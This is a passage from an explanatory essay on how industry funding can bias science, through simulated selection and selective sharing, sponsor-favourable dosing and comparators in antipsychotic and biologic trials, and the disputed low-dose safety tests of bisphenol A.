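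Smaller grants lead to the same result more slowly. If the money raises output by only 20 per cent, the favourable method takes five generations to account for more than half of all papers. If another funder raised the other researchers' output by the same percentage, the favourable method's share would stay at 30 per cent.

### Misleading policymakers with real results

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the scientists themselves can end up wrong. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a situation in which the scientists discover the truth but policymakers still don't believe it. The company in this model only chooses which results to pass on, without funding anyone or affecting any experiment.

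Scientists again compare two options, one of which succeeds half the time and the other slightly more often. They all use the same sound method. Policymakers, who do no experiments, begin by doubting that the second option is better and revise their opinions after hearing from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every result but forwards only those that make the worse option look better. Weatherall and colleagues call this *selective sharing*. The tobacco industry did something similar in 1954, when it sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

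In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better if they listened to more scientists, if the difference between the options was large, or if each study was large. Study size mattered because the propagandist depends on results that are misleading by chance, and small studies produce many more of them.

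In one of the settings that Weatherall and colleagues used, the better option succeeds 55 per cent of the time. A study of ten patients then has about a 26 per cent chance of finding success in fewer than half of them. With 100 patients the chance falls to about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 to less than 0.1 per cent. If scientists divide 1,000 patients into a hundred studies of ten, the propagandist can expect about 26 misleading results to pass on. Ten studies of 100 would yield one or two, and a single study of 1,000 would almost certainly yield none. Each small study is weak evidence, but 26 that all favour the worse option can look convincing to someone who hasn't seen the other 74.

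More research doesn't necessarily protect the public either. If policymakers have time to listen to only a few scientists, a larger field gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from, but policymakers hear no more of the other results. A long scientific debate can have a similar effect because it gives the propagandist more time.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes the results selectively. Here too, small studies worked best. A company that could afford 1,000 patients would mislead most by running 1,000 studies of one patient each and reporting only those in which the better option failed. No journal would publish such studies, but for the same reason ten small trials would serve the company better than one large one. Selectively sharing independent researchers' results was often more effective than running experiments,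 especially in a large field working on a difficult problem. It is also cheaper, and critics can't dismiss the results as industry research.

In a variation on the model, a journalist with no stake in the outcome reports one result supporting each side in every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reports everything or chooses results at random.

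The two models call for different remedies. A reviewer who collected every study would not be misled by selective sharing, because the misleading results would be a minority. Collecting every study wouldn't help much in a field that industrial selection had already changed. A reviewer who combined a hundred accurate studies would get a very precise estimate of how well the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but wouldn't learn whether they kept patients alive.

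### Testing the models against the case

Holman and Bruner's result depends on the scientists in their simulation taking one another's findings at face value. If Lown knew that a colleague was counting heartbeats instead of deaths, he could give the colleague's results less weight, and doubling the number of those results would do less to persuade him. Cardiologists openly disagreed about methods, so the simulation probably exaggerates how easily extra output would sway experts. It may better describe an ordinary doctor who reads that a drug is effective and doesn't ask how the researchers measured effectiveness.

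Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto questioned another assumption, that the company knows in advance whose methods favour its product. In their own simulation, the company has to learn this by funding some of 100 scientists and observing the results. It becomes more likely to renew a scientist's funding when it likes the results. The two researchers expected that having to learn would make industrial selection much weaker, but the company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When methods differed widely enough, it could even lead them to agree on the wrong answer.

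In their simulation, only funded scientists produce results, so when the company is the sole funder, anyone it rejects contributes nothing to the debate. This assumption makes the company's task easier. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made the task harder, and the field then went wrong only if methods were more varied. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest exploring lotteries for research grants, usually among proposals that have passed a quality check. They did not run a merit-based funder in the same simulation, so they haven't compared the two policies directly.

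The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model are also naive. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but do not allow for the propagandist's selection of results, and they may count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented double counting, the propagandist was less effective but could still mislead the policymakers. The researchers suggest that policymakers might learn to discount filtered evidence, but they cite earlier work in which reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources led to lasting polarisation.

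These simulations show that honest scientists can produce a biased literature. They don't establish how often this happens or how much of the enthusiasm for heart-rhythm drugs it explains. To find out, historians would need to know what methods researchers used before they received company money, and which applicants the companies turned down. They could then compare the later output and trainees of funded researchers with those of similar researchers who had no such funding. If funded researchers changed their methods after receiving the money, that would suggest that companies influenced them rather than selected them for their methods. Holman and Bruner provide this kind of before-and-after evidence for Morganroth, but their account of the field as a whole is a narrative without counts.

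Winkle's career fits their account only in part. The cancelled contracts are good evidence that companies selected researchers by their approach. But Winkle changed his approach in response to evidence, which the scientists in the simulation never do. The timing also fits poorly, because Lown published his hypothesis in 1979 and suppression was the usual measure within about a decade, too soon for several generations of trainees. Much of the change must have come from established researchers adopting a method that was already becoming standard.

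Researchers also had their own reasons to adopt the method. A quick, cheap method lets a scientist publish more, so it could spread without any help from industry as others copied productive researchers. Survival trials were also hard to plan. Echt and colleagues note that earlier studies had failed to show that the drugs prevented sudden death, for several possible reasons, including too few patients or the wrong drugs. According to a trial record in CDEK, a database at Washington University in St. Louis, a full-scale trial seemed premature in 1981 and 1982 because nobody knew which drugs worked best. The planners began with a pilot study of 502 patients and did not finish recruiting them until the summer of 1985.

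Marketing was another reason doctors prescribed the drugs so widely. Maloney describes a large campaign in which journal advertisements played down the risk that the drugs could cause abnormal rhythms. Companies could have sold large quantities of the drugs this way whatever methods academic cardiologists preferred.

Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that rules on which drugs may enter the market limit industrial selection by reducing the variety of methods. If the FDA had required evidence that the drugs improved survival, the companies would have had much less reason to seek out researchers who measured heart rhythm instead. This also helps to explain the companies' interest in a conference about how the FDA should judge the drugs.

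Many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in CAST, the trial that discredited the drugs. Whatever the companies' reasons for funding them, they helped to run a study that measured deaths once a public agency was willing to pay for it.

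## Antipsychotic drug trials: choosing the comparison

The CAST investigators needed only a placebo comparison to show that the heart-rhythm drugs they tested were killing people. When several treatments for a disease already work, doctors also need *head-to-head* trials, which compare the treatments with one another. A company that pays for such a trial can usually decide how the doctors running it will use both its own drug and the competitor's.

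Researchers have closely studied head-to-head trials of antipsychotics, the main drugs for schizophrenia. From the 1990s, companies brought out a second generation of these drugs, including Janssen's risperidone and Lilly's olanzapine. Psychiatrists in wealthy countries largely switched to the newer drugs and then had to choose among them.

### The sponsor's drug usually wins

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared second-generation antipsychotics. Drug companies had helped fund 33 of them. The researchers took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, hid the drugs' names and doses, and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsors to judge which drug did better. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30.

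The researchers also grouped 21 of the reports by the two drugs compared and the sponsor. Eighteen of the 21 favoured the sponsor's drug, and the overall conclusion about the same two drugs could change with the sponsor.

The two doctors had no way to record a draw. On their six-point scale, an abstract that described the drugs as about equal still counted as a win for the sponsor if it used minor advantages to present the sponsor's drug as successful. The 90 per cent figure therefore partly measures how the abstracts were worded. Opposite verdicts can also both be true. One trial might find that olanzapine controls symptoms better than a competitor, and another that it is worse for patients' weight, since it often causes weight gain.

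Pooling the trials gives a more consistent ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants to compare how much each drug reduced symptoms. Olanzapine did better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. But pooling trials from rival companies cancels their biases only if the companies favored their own drugs about equally and ran similar numbers of trials.

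### Doses and other design choices

Two members of Heres's team read the full reports, this time knowing who the sponsors were, and looked for anything in the design that might have helped the sponsor's drug. Their most concrete examples concern dose. By the mid-1990s, several studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses caused more movement problems, such as stiffness and tremor, without controlling symptoms better. Janssen's own trials used ranges such as 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Some also set a minimum of 4 mg, so doctors could not go below that if a patient had side effects.

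Other trials set the comparator's dose too low. Several capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues describe as the most effective. In some trials, patients on clozapine took less than 400 mg a day on average, although earlier research had found that 600 or even 900 mg could help people who had not responded to other drugs. The later pooled analysis found that clozapine doses above 400 mg were more effective than risperidone.

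The dose can reverse the ranking of two drugs. Suppose a company wants to compare its new drug with an old one. A patient counts as a success if the drug relieves the symptoms and the patient keeps taking it. The table gives invented results for every 100 patients.

| Treatment | Symptoms improve | Improve but stop because of side effects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, usual dose | 60 | 5 | 55 |
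| Old drug, usual dose | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Old drug, half the usual dose | 47 | 2 | 45 |
| Old drug, twice the usual dose | 70 | 25 | 45 |

The old drug beats the new one by ten percentage points at its usual dose, but loses by ten at half that dose because it relieves fewer people's symptoms. It also loses at double the dose, because it works no better and 25 patients stop taking it. With 400 patients in each group, a ten-point difference in either direction would have a p-value below 0.01. At half or double the dose, the better drug would lose even if the company assigned patients at random, kept doctors and patients unaware of who was taking what, and reported every result accurately.

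How fast doctors raise the dose can matter as much as the dose itself. Patients have to start risperidone and clozapine at a low dose and increase it in steps, while they can start olanzapine at full strength. In a short trial, a drug that needs a slow start has less time to work. Raising its dose faster would give it more time but could cause more side effects.

The choice of patients can also favour one drug. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when trials compared it with several newer drugs. Some patients in those trials may already have tried risperidone without success, which would put it at a disadvantage, but the reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded them. The appropriate dose can also depend on the patients' symptoms. Doctors use 50 to 300 mg of amisulpride for people whose main symptoms are *negative*, such as withdrawal and lack of emotion,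 and 400 to 800 mg for *positive* symptoms, such as hallucinations. A trial that tests the low dose in people with both kinds of symptoms will undertreat some patients.

Researchers can also choose a lenient standard of success. In a *non-inferiority* trial, they try to show that one drug is not much worse than another, and they must decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues found two reports in which a drug could pass with just over 60 per cent of the comparator's effect. If the comparator lowered a symptom score by 20 points, researchers could call the other drug equivalent even if the data were compatible with a reduction of little more than 12 points.

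When patients drop out, researchers can also choose whether to count each dropout's last recorded score as the final one or analyse only the people who stayed. In a conference report on sertindole, another antipsychotic, the first method showed no significant difference from risperidone, and the report presented the result of the second in detail. Some trials also continued beyond the first weeks only with patients who had responded, and measured further improvement in that group.

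Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative. They could not prove that any of these choices changed a result, and thought that testing this would require repeating a trial without the suspect feature. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not accuse the sponsors of trying to mislead. Some of the earliest trials may have used high doses of risperidone because nobody yet knew the best dose.

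Dosing disputes also arise in publicly funded trials. In CATIE, an American trial, patients stayed on olanzapine longer than on the other drugs. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that some critics attributed this to olanzapine's higher relative dose. Patients on olanzapine typically took about 20 mg, which psychiatrists generally consider equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but those on ziprasidone averaged 113 mg. Choosing fair doses is hard even for researchers without a financial stake, and a sponsor also has a reason to resolve the uncertainty in its own favour.

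Sponsors are also well placed to do so because they usually write the *protocol*, the plan that specifies the doses, patients and comparator. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined the protocols of 69 company-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. The sponsor appeared to have written 68 of them, although the researchers sometimes had to infer this from signs such as a company logo. Academics analysed the data independently in only two trials.

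### Why quality checks miss the bias

A badly chosen dose doesn't break any rule on the checklists reviewers use to judge trials. The *risk ratios* in the table, from the 2017 Cochrane review of 75 papers, show how much this may matter. Each ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

| Feature | Papers combined | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
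|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry studies did too. The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests that some bias enters when authors interpret their data. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful effects, too few to tell whether industry studies reported them differently.

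Industry studies did no worse on the other standard checks, which covered randomisation, concealing the next patient's treatment from the doctors enrolling patients, follow-up, and whether researchers reported the outcomes they had planned. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". She wanted reviewers to treat industry sponsorship as a risk of bias in its own right.

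Sismondo goes further and argues that the review shows industry funding itself biases trials, but an association alone can't establish that. The association also varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, five of which found a significant association. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found a significant association.

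### Do companies simply pick winners?

The main innocent explanation is still that companies drop weak drugs before paying for late-stage trials, which cost about $35 million each on average. But this explanation conflicts with *equipoise*, the ethical principle that researchers should randomly assign patients to treatments only when there is genuine uncertainty about which is better. Otherwise they would knowingly give some patients the worse treatment.

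If the planners of head-to-head trials could not predict which drug would win, the sponsor's drug should come out ahead about half the time. At those odds, the probability of 27 or more wins in 30 trials is about four in a million. So the planners could foresee many of the results, many losing trials were never published, or authors described close results as wins.

A sponsor's confidence doesn't always make a trial unethical, because doctors may still disagree about the drugs and a regulator may need the evidence. A trial is harder to defend when the sponsor's confidence comes from how it plans to use the comparator. In the invented example, patients on half the usual dose of the old drug would be less likely to get better than if they had taken the usual dose outside the trial. Similarly, Heres and colleagues argue that researchers learn almost nothing from measuring weight gain again if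 they already know that the sponsor's drug causes little and the comparator causes a lot.

Skill at picking good drugs also can't explain why the same drug would win when its maker pays for the trial and lose when a competitor does. Oostrom measured this difference by comparing the same drug pairs under different sponsors, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo illustrate the calculation. In trials with the manufacturer's involvement, 47 per cent of patients on paroxetine responded (their depression score fell by at least half), compared with 31 per cent on placebo. The drug's advantage was 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25 per cent responded to paroxetine and 23 per cent to placebo, an advantage of two points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two advantages,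 14 points. Subtracting the placebo results matters because patients in the sponsored trials did better on placebo too.

Oostrom then put all the drug pairs on a common scale. On average, a drug beat the placebo, or the weakest treatment in its trial, by 0.35 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the results varied. Sponsorship added 0.17, which is 49 per cent of that average. The effect was larger, at 83 per cent, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, and smaller, at 39 per cent, for pairs with at least one trial not funded by industry. This pattern would make sense if each company's trials favour its own drug, because a comparison between rivals' trials would then include two biases in opposite directions.

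Luck is one remaining innocent explanation, but it seems to account for little of the estimate, which fell by just 15 per cent when Oostrom used only trials published after approval. Luck could matter because companies test a drug early, and regulators are more likely to approve it if its first trials go unusually well. Later trials by other researchers would then look worse even if nobody had favoured the drug.

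The evidence is weaker for antipsychotics, the drugs that Heres and colleagues studied. They make up about a quarter of Oostrom's data. The sponsor's drug did better in nine of the 12 combinations of antipsychotics with varying sponsorship, but the overall effect for these drugs was not statistically significant. It also did not differ significantly from the effect for antidepressants, so the data can't show whether antipsychotics are an exception.

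### Hidden trials or biased designs?

Oostrom found 77 unpublished trials and used them to estimate how much of the sponsorship effect came from selective publication. The estimate depends on how many other trials are missing. Adding each of these trials once reduced the effect by 20 per cent. But Oostrom's data included results for only 23 per cent of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials took place for every one with results. If each known unpublished trial represented four, the effect would fall by about half. If every trial in the data, published or not, represented four, and the missing ones resembled the known unpublished trials, the effect would fall by about 90 per cent.

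Only the first of these figures uses trials that Oostrom had. The other two depend on the assumption that the missing trials had results like those of the unpublished trials that came to light, and all three are imprecise. Selective publication clearly matters, but the data don't show whether it accounts for a fifth of the effect or nearly all of it.

To estimate the role of design, Oostrom predicted each drug's performance from the trial's size and length, the dose, and the patients' age, sex, initial illness and dropout rate. These features explained about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect. The confidence interval runs from minus 38 to 45 per cent, so the features could explain almost half of the effect, or sponsors' choices on these points could have made their own drugs look worse.

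This finding can be consistent with that of Heres and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. Oostrom used a standard measure of improvement for every trial, which removed any advantage a sponsor gained by choosing a favorable outcome measure. The data didn't cover how quickly doctors raised the dose or whether the comparator had already failed to help the patients. One check grouped trials by the lowest dose in each treatment group, so it would not detect that a comparison group allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone. The study is good evidence against large differences in the features that Oostrom measured, mainly in antidepressant trials, but it did not test much of the list that Heres and colleagues compiled.

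### Trials without a competitor

A company can also leave a competitor's drug out of a trial, rather than give it at an unhelpful dose. Biologics are drugs whose active ingredient comes from a living organism, and they include many expensive treatments for cancer and arthritis. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 157 trials of biologics that three leading medical journals published between 2018 and 2020. Industry had funded 120 of them.

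In their table, 79 of 116 industry-funded trials (68 per cent) used a placebo or no comparator, compared with 17 of 35 other trials (49 per cent). Their abstract gives 78 per cent for industry-funded trials, but the table's counts match the statistical test they report. The main result was positive and statistically significant in 85 per cent of the industry-funded trials assessed for this and 67 per cent of the others.

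The choice of comparator might explain part of that gap. When Gazendam and colleagues separated trials with an active comparator from the rest, they found no significant difference between industry and other funding in either group. They had not planned this analysis, though, and some of the groups were small.

A placebo is the right comparator when no good treatment exists, or when a regulator first needs to know whether a drug works. But doctors who already have an effective drug need to know whether the new one is better. Without a head-to-head trial, they may compare how each drug did against placebo in separate trials, which is weaker evidence because the patients and conditions differ.

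A similar pattern appears before trials produce any results. Seidler, Hunter and colleagues (2019), in *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics*, examined all 1,433 trials of treatments and other interventions registered in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry in 2017. Of those with industry involvement, 40 per cent used an active comparator, such as standard care or another treatment, compared with 58 per cent of the rest. Selective publication can't explain this difference, because the registry includes unpublished trials. Some of it may be due to industry trials being more likely to be early ones, which often test how the body handles a drug before comparing it with alternatives. Seidler and colleagues did not adjust for this.

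They found no significant difference in randomisation, which 70 per cent of industry trials and 73 per cent of the others used. Goswami, Tsalik and colleagues (2014) had suspected a difference in the field they studied, but they also found no significant one in *A cross-sectional analysis of HIV and hepatitis C clinical trials*. Among 477 registered drug trials, those with industry sponsors were 1.13 times as likely to use randomisation after adjustment for features such as size and stage, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.56. The industry trials were also larger, with a median of 120 participants against 60. These findings count against the idea that companies run sloppier trials. But they are compatible with bias in the choice of comparator, because researchers can randomise patients perfectly between a new drug and a poor alternative.

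### What trial registration changed

Leading medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005. In 2007, American regulators made it compulsory for trials of products that companies intended to submit for approval. Seidler and colleagues cite an audit of 28 journals in the first half of 2017, which found that researchers had registered 95 per cent of the published trials.

The sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured declined gradually after 2005 and was significantly smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. But only 12 per cent of the sample had a number in the main American registry, and the registered trials came about ten years later on average, so it is difficult to separate the effect of registration from other changes during those years.

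A registration rule works only if researchers follow it. Companies complied better than universities and hospitals in the Australian and New Zealand registry, where researchers had registered 83 per cent of industry trials before enrolling the first participant, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Registering a trial also doesn't guarantee that its results will appear, as Oostrom's 163 antidepressant trials show.

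Registration does even less to prevent a poor choice of comparator. The company in the invented example could register its trial a year in advance and list the old drug at half its usual dose. Registry staff check that an entry is complete, but they don't require the sponsor to show that the comparison is fair or useful to doctors. A reader who knows the old drug well might notice the low dose, but someone combining dozens of trials could easily miss it.

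Heres and colleagues suggested dealing with this before a trial begins. The sponsor could ask the competitor to recommend a dose and a schedule for increasing it, since a manufacturer knows its own drug best, or it could consult independent experts and name them in the published report. Regulators could also review the protocol early enough to correct obvious flaws. Asking the competitor is an easy and sensible safeguard for a head-to-head trial, but it doesn't help when the sponsor has chosen a placebo, because there is no competitor to ask.

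## Bisphenol A: choosing the test animal

Drug companies usually hope that their trials will show an effect, but a company whose chemical gets into food hopes that safety tests won't. The tests are less likely to show an effect if the animals barely respond to that kind of chemical. Toxicologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether tests of bisphenol A (BPA) missed effects for this reason.

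Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic, and the resins that line food cans. Small amounts leach into food, and *Advancing human health risk assessment* reports detectable levels in the urine of 93 per cent of Americans aged six and over. BPA can act like the hormone oestrogen. Researchers tested it as a synthetic oestrogen in the 1930s, according to LatestLY's *EU Ban on BPA Chemical in Food Packaging Takes Effect*, but turned to diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors later gave to pregnant women. Both sides agree that very large doses of BPA harm laboratory animals, but disagree about low doses, closer to what people swallow.

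### When finding nothing means little

Suppose researchers give a chemical to male mice to see whether it enlarges the prostate. The dose raises average prostate weight by one standard deviation in a sensitive strain and by a tenth of that in an insensitive one. With 28 treated mice, 28 untreated mice and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the researchers would detect the effect in about 96 per cent of experiments on the sensitive strain and 7 per cent of those on the insensitive one.

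If the chemical had no effect, either experiment would give a null result 95 per cent of the time. In the sensitive strain, a null result is good evidence against the effect, because it would occur only 4 per cent of the time if the effect were real. In the insensitive strain, it would occur 93 per cent of the time even if the effect were real, so readers learn almost nothing from an accurate report of it. Adding animals is a poor remedy, because the researchers would need more than 1,500 insensitive mice per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, whereas seven sensitive mice per group would give them a 40 per cent chance.

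Researchers can check whether their animals respond to oestrogens by including a *positive control*, a group given a substance known to cause the effect, such as the established oestrogen DES. If the DES group responds and the BPA group doesn't, the null result is evidence that BPA doesn't cause the effect. If neither group responds, the experiment has failed, because nobody can tell whether BPA was harmless or the test couldn't detect an oestrogen. A null result from a study with no positive control leaves the same uncertainty, but readers are less likely to notice it.

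### The split between funders

In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2005) counted 115 low-dose studies in live animals published by December 2004. Of these, 94 reported significant effects, including more than 90 per cent of the government-funded studies but none of the industry-funded ones. If every study was funded by either government or industry, it follows that at most 104 were government-funded and at least 11 were industry-funded.

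The count was a response to a report that Hughes had co-written at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis with funding from the American Plastics Council. That report reviewed only 19 studies and concluded that the evidence for low-dose effects was weak. Frederick vom Saal, a biologist at the University of Missouri, was also a party to the dispute, because his laboratory had reported that low doses of BPA enlarged the prostates of mice.

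Vom Saal and Hughes suggested two reasons why some studies had found no effect from bisphenol A. Many had used a strain of rat unsuitable for studying oestrogens, and some industry-funded studies had ignored the results of their own positive controls.

The split is much larger than the pooled funding effect in medicine, but the count doesn't separate the effect of the funder from that of the type of study. Companies tended to pay for large safety tests of the kind regulators require, while governments paid for many small exploratory experiments. A large test funded by the Japanese health ministry also found no effects in rats, at doses from 0.2 to 200 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day (µg/kg/day). Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, cites this test and adds that exploratory researchers often leave negative results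 unpublished, which could inflate the government figure.

### Which animals, and how much oestrogen?

Rochelle Tyl directed several of the industry-funded studies at RTI International, a research organisation that tests chemicals under contract. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) argued that her rat study could not have detected low-dose effects. They said the strain of rat she used needed at least 50 µg/kg/day of ethinyl oestradiol, the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, to show effects of the kind she examined. Women on the pill take about 0.3 µg/kg/day.

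The rat study had no positive control. Tyl replied that regulators' guidelines did not require one, because earlier work had validated the outcomes. Rats from the same supplier had responded to the natural hormone oestradiol in another study, and a government programme had detected the effects of ethinyl oestradiol in rats of this type. She also argued that sensitivity varies from tissue to tissue, so no strain is more sensitive overall. These are fair objections to calling the rats insensitive to every oestrogen. But the oestradiol study used a high dose of a potent hormone, about 180 to 200 µg/kg/day, so it doesn't show that the rats would respond to a low dose of a weak oestrogen.

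European regulators then asked for tests in mice. This time Tyl included a positive control, about 80 to 120 µg/kg/day of oestradiol in the feed, and the mice responded. Myers and colleagues thought this dose was too high to be reassuring about the test's sensitivity. They cited an experiment in the same strain in which DES brought forward puberty at 0.02 µg/kg/day and BPA did so at 20 µg/kg/day, which made DES a thousand times as potent. By that ratio, a test that detects a strong oestrogen only at 100 µg/kg/day or more would miss BPA at doses below about 100,000 µg/kg/day.

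Tyl answered that she had chosen the dose that produced the widest range of effects, and that the uterus had responded at a tenth of that concentration. The same ratio would still put the threshold for BPA at around 10,000 µg/kg/day, far above the low doses in dispute. But the ratio isn't constant. Myers and colleagues also describe a separate response in cells, for which BPA is about as potent as oestradiol.

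Her better argument was about how the dose enters the body. The gut and liver convert more than 95 per cent of swallowed BPA into an inactive form before it reaches the general circulation. Many exploratory researchers had injected BPA or implanted a capsule or pump under the skin, which avoids most of this conversion. People take in BPA mainly by eating and drinking, so a weak response to BPA in feed may reflect normal exposure rather than a fault in the test. This argument doesn't apply to all the low-dose findings, because the mothers of vom Saal's mice had swallowed their BPA, at 2 and 20 µg/kg/day.

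Two industry-funded teams tried to repeat vom Saal's result with more mice. They found no effect on the prostate from BPA or from DES, their positive control. Myers and colleagues say that neither paper acknowledged the control's failure, and that a government expert panel rejected both studies as unusable. According to Tyl, vom Saal had recommended the DES dose, and nobody had replicated the reported effect of such a low oral dose on the prostate. A positive control works only if researchers already agree that it should produce the effect, and they didn't agree about this dose of DES.

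*Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* (Hengstler et al., 2011) rejects the claim that Tyl's animals were insensitive, and considers the obvious explanation for the null results to be that low doses do no harm. It notes that vom Saal's laboratory has closed its mouse colony. Nobody can now check whether those mice were unusually sensitive or the original finding was a false positive.

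Even a sensitive animal is of little use if the measurement is poor. Myers and colleagues noticed that the prostates of untreated mice in Tyl's study weighed more than 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 elsewhere, and suspected that her staff had included other tissue. Tyl said that her mice were older. Age explains part of the difference, but her table shows that prostates from mice of the same strain in other laboratories weighed about 46 milligrams at 16 to 17 weeks and 58 at 23 weeks. In her study, they weighed 72 to 74 milligrams at 16 to 19 weeks.

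### Standardised tests and sensitive ones

Tyl's studies followed Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for record-keeping, staff training and inspection. American regulators introduced GLP in 1978 after an investigation of private testing laboratories. In 1983 a court convicted three men from one of those laboratories, Industrial Bio-Test, of doctoring data. Separate guidelines specify how many animals a laboratory should use and what it should measure. Together, GLP and these guidelines let an outsider reconstruct a study and compare it with others.

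Regulators had good reasons to prefer such studies. Tyl's mouse experiment used 28 animals of each sex per group and six doses of BPA, while vom Saal's prostate result came from six or seven males per group and two doses. A small experiment is more likely to miss a real effect, and any effect it does find is more likely to be a fluke. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* reports that the FDA dismissed seven of eight low-dose studies between 2009 and 2013. The agency's reasons included unclear methods, fewer than three doses, fewer than ten replicates and outcomes it did not consider meaningful.

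Chance differences between untreated animals were another concern. In *Comparison of Study Controls*, Ohsako and Tohyama (2005) object to critics who discounted their finding that BPA reduced sperm production because the treated animals' results were similar to those of untreated animals in another of their experiments. Animals from the same experiment are normally the right comparison, but a small effect is less convincing if untreated animals differ that much from one experiment to the next.

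A standardised study can be traceable and comparable with others but still too insensitive to detect the effect in question. Tyl's team measured organ weights, fertility, the timing of puberty and visible tissue damage. Myers and colleagues cite a study in which conventional staining showed no change in the prostate after low doses of BPA, but antibodies that picked out particular cells revealed abnormal growth. Tyl replied that many of the newer measures had not been validated, and that exploratory researchers rarely followed an early change to see whether it led to disease. A highly sensitive test can also pick up harmless changes.

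When a study reports a null result, the reader can ask whether it could have detected an effect if there were one. The methods section should show whether a positive control responded, whether its dose was low enough to be a fair test, and whether the researchers measured the relevant outcome at an age when it would appear. For a positive result, the reader can ask how easily the study would have found an effect if there were none, and look at the number of animals, the number of outcomes tested and any attempts at replication.

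### One set of rats for both sides

US government agencies tried to settle the dispute with a joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, which began in 2012. An FDA laboratory ran the core study, a two-year GLP test in rats. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) paid university researchers to examine other outcomes. These researchers used animals raised in the same conditions and given the same doses as those in the core study, and did not know which animals had received which dose (European Food Safety Authority, *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, 2023).

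The FDA laboratory gave the animals BPA directly by mouth and monitored their housing for it, according to *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*. The monitoring mattered because BPA in a cage can also reach untreated animals and hide a difference between the groups.

The university researchers reported effects at 2.5 µg/kg/day, the lowest dose tested. Rosenfeld, Soto and colleagues list effects in the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart, and propose that regulators treat this dose as the lowest known to cause harm. In some tissues the effect did not grow steadily with the dose. Hormones can behave this way, and Myers and colleagues cite experiments in which a little oestrogen stimulated the prostate and a lot inhibited it. But when researchers test many outcomes, chance also produces effects that appear at one dose and not at the next, and Tyl treats the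 lack of a trend as a sign that the chemical may not be responsible.

EHN's *Exposed* criticised the government's side for using statistics that made differences hard to detect, and for issuing a press release that played down the effects that did appear. Williams concluded in The Scientist (*A landmark study on BPA leaves scientists at odds*) that the programme had highlighted the divisions it was meant to resolve. NIEHS (2021) reported that the final compendium suggested current regulatory studies may not detect all potential hazards.

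The shared animals make it harder to blame the disagreement on strain, dose or feed. Public agencies ran and paid for both parts, so the source of the money can't easily explain it either. The remaining differences were over which outcomes to measure and what counts as harm. Industry funding may have shaped the earlier literature, but researchers still disagreed without it.

### Europe's new limit

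The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary safe intake of 4 µg/kg/day in 2015, according to its plain-language summary of the re-evaluation. In April 2023 it cut this by a factor of 20,000, to 0.0002 µg/kg/day (0.2 nanograms). *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), a commentary that supports the new limit, explains that EFSA fixed its review method in advance and included both standardised and exploratory studies. EFSA based the new limit on an increase in Th-17 cells, a type of immune cell, in mice.

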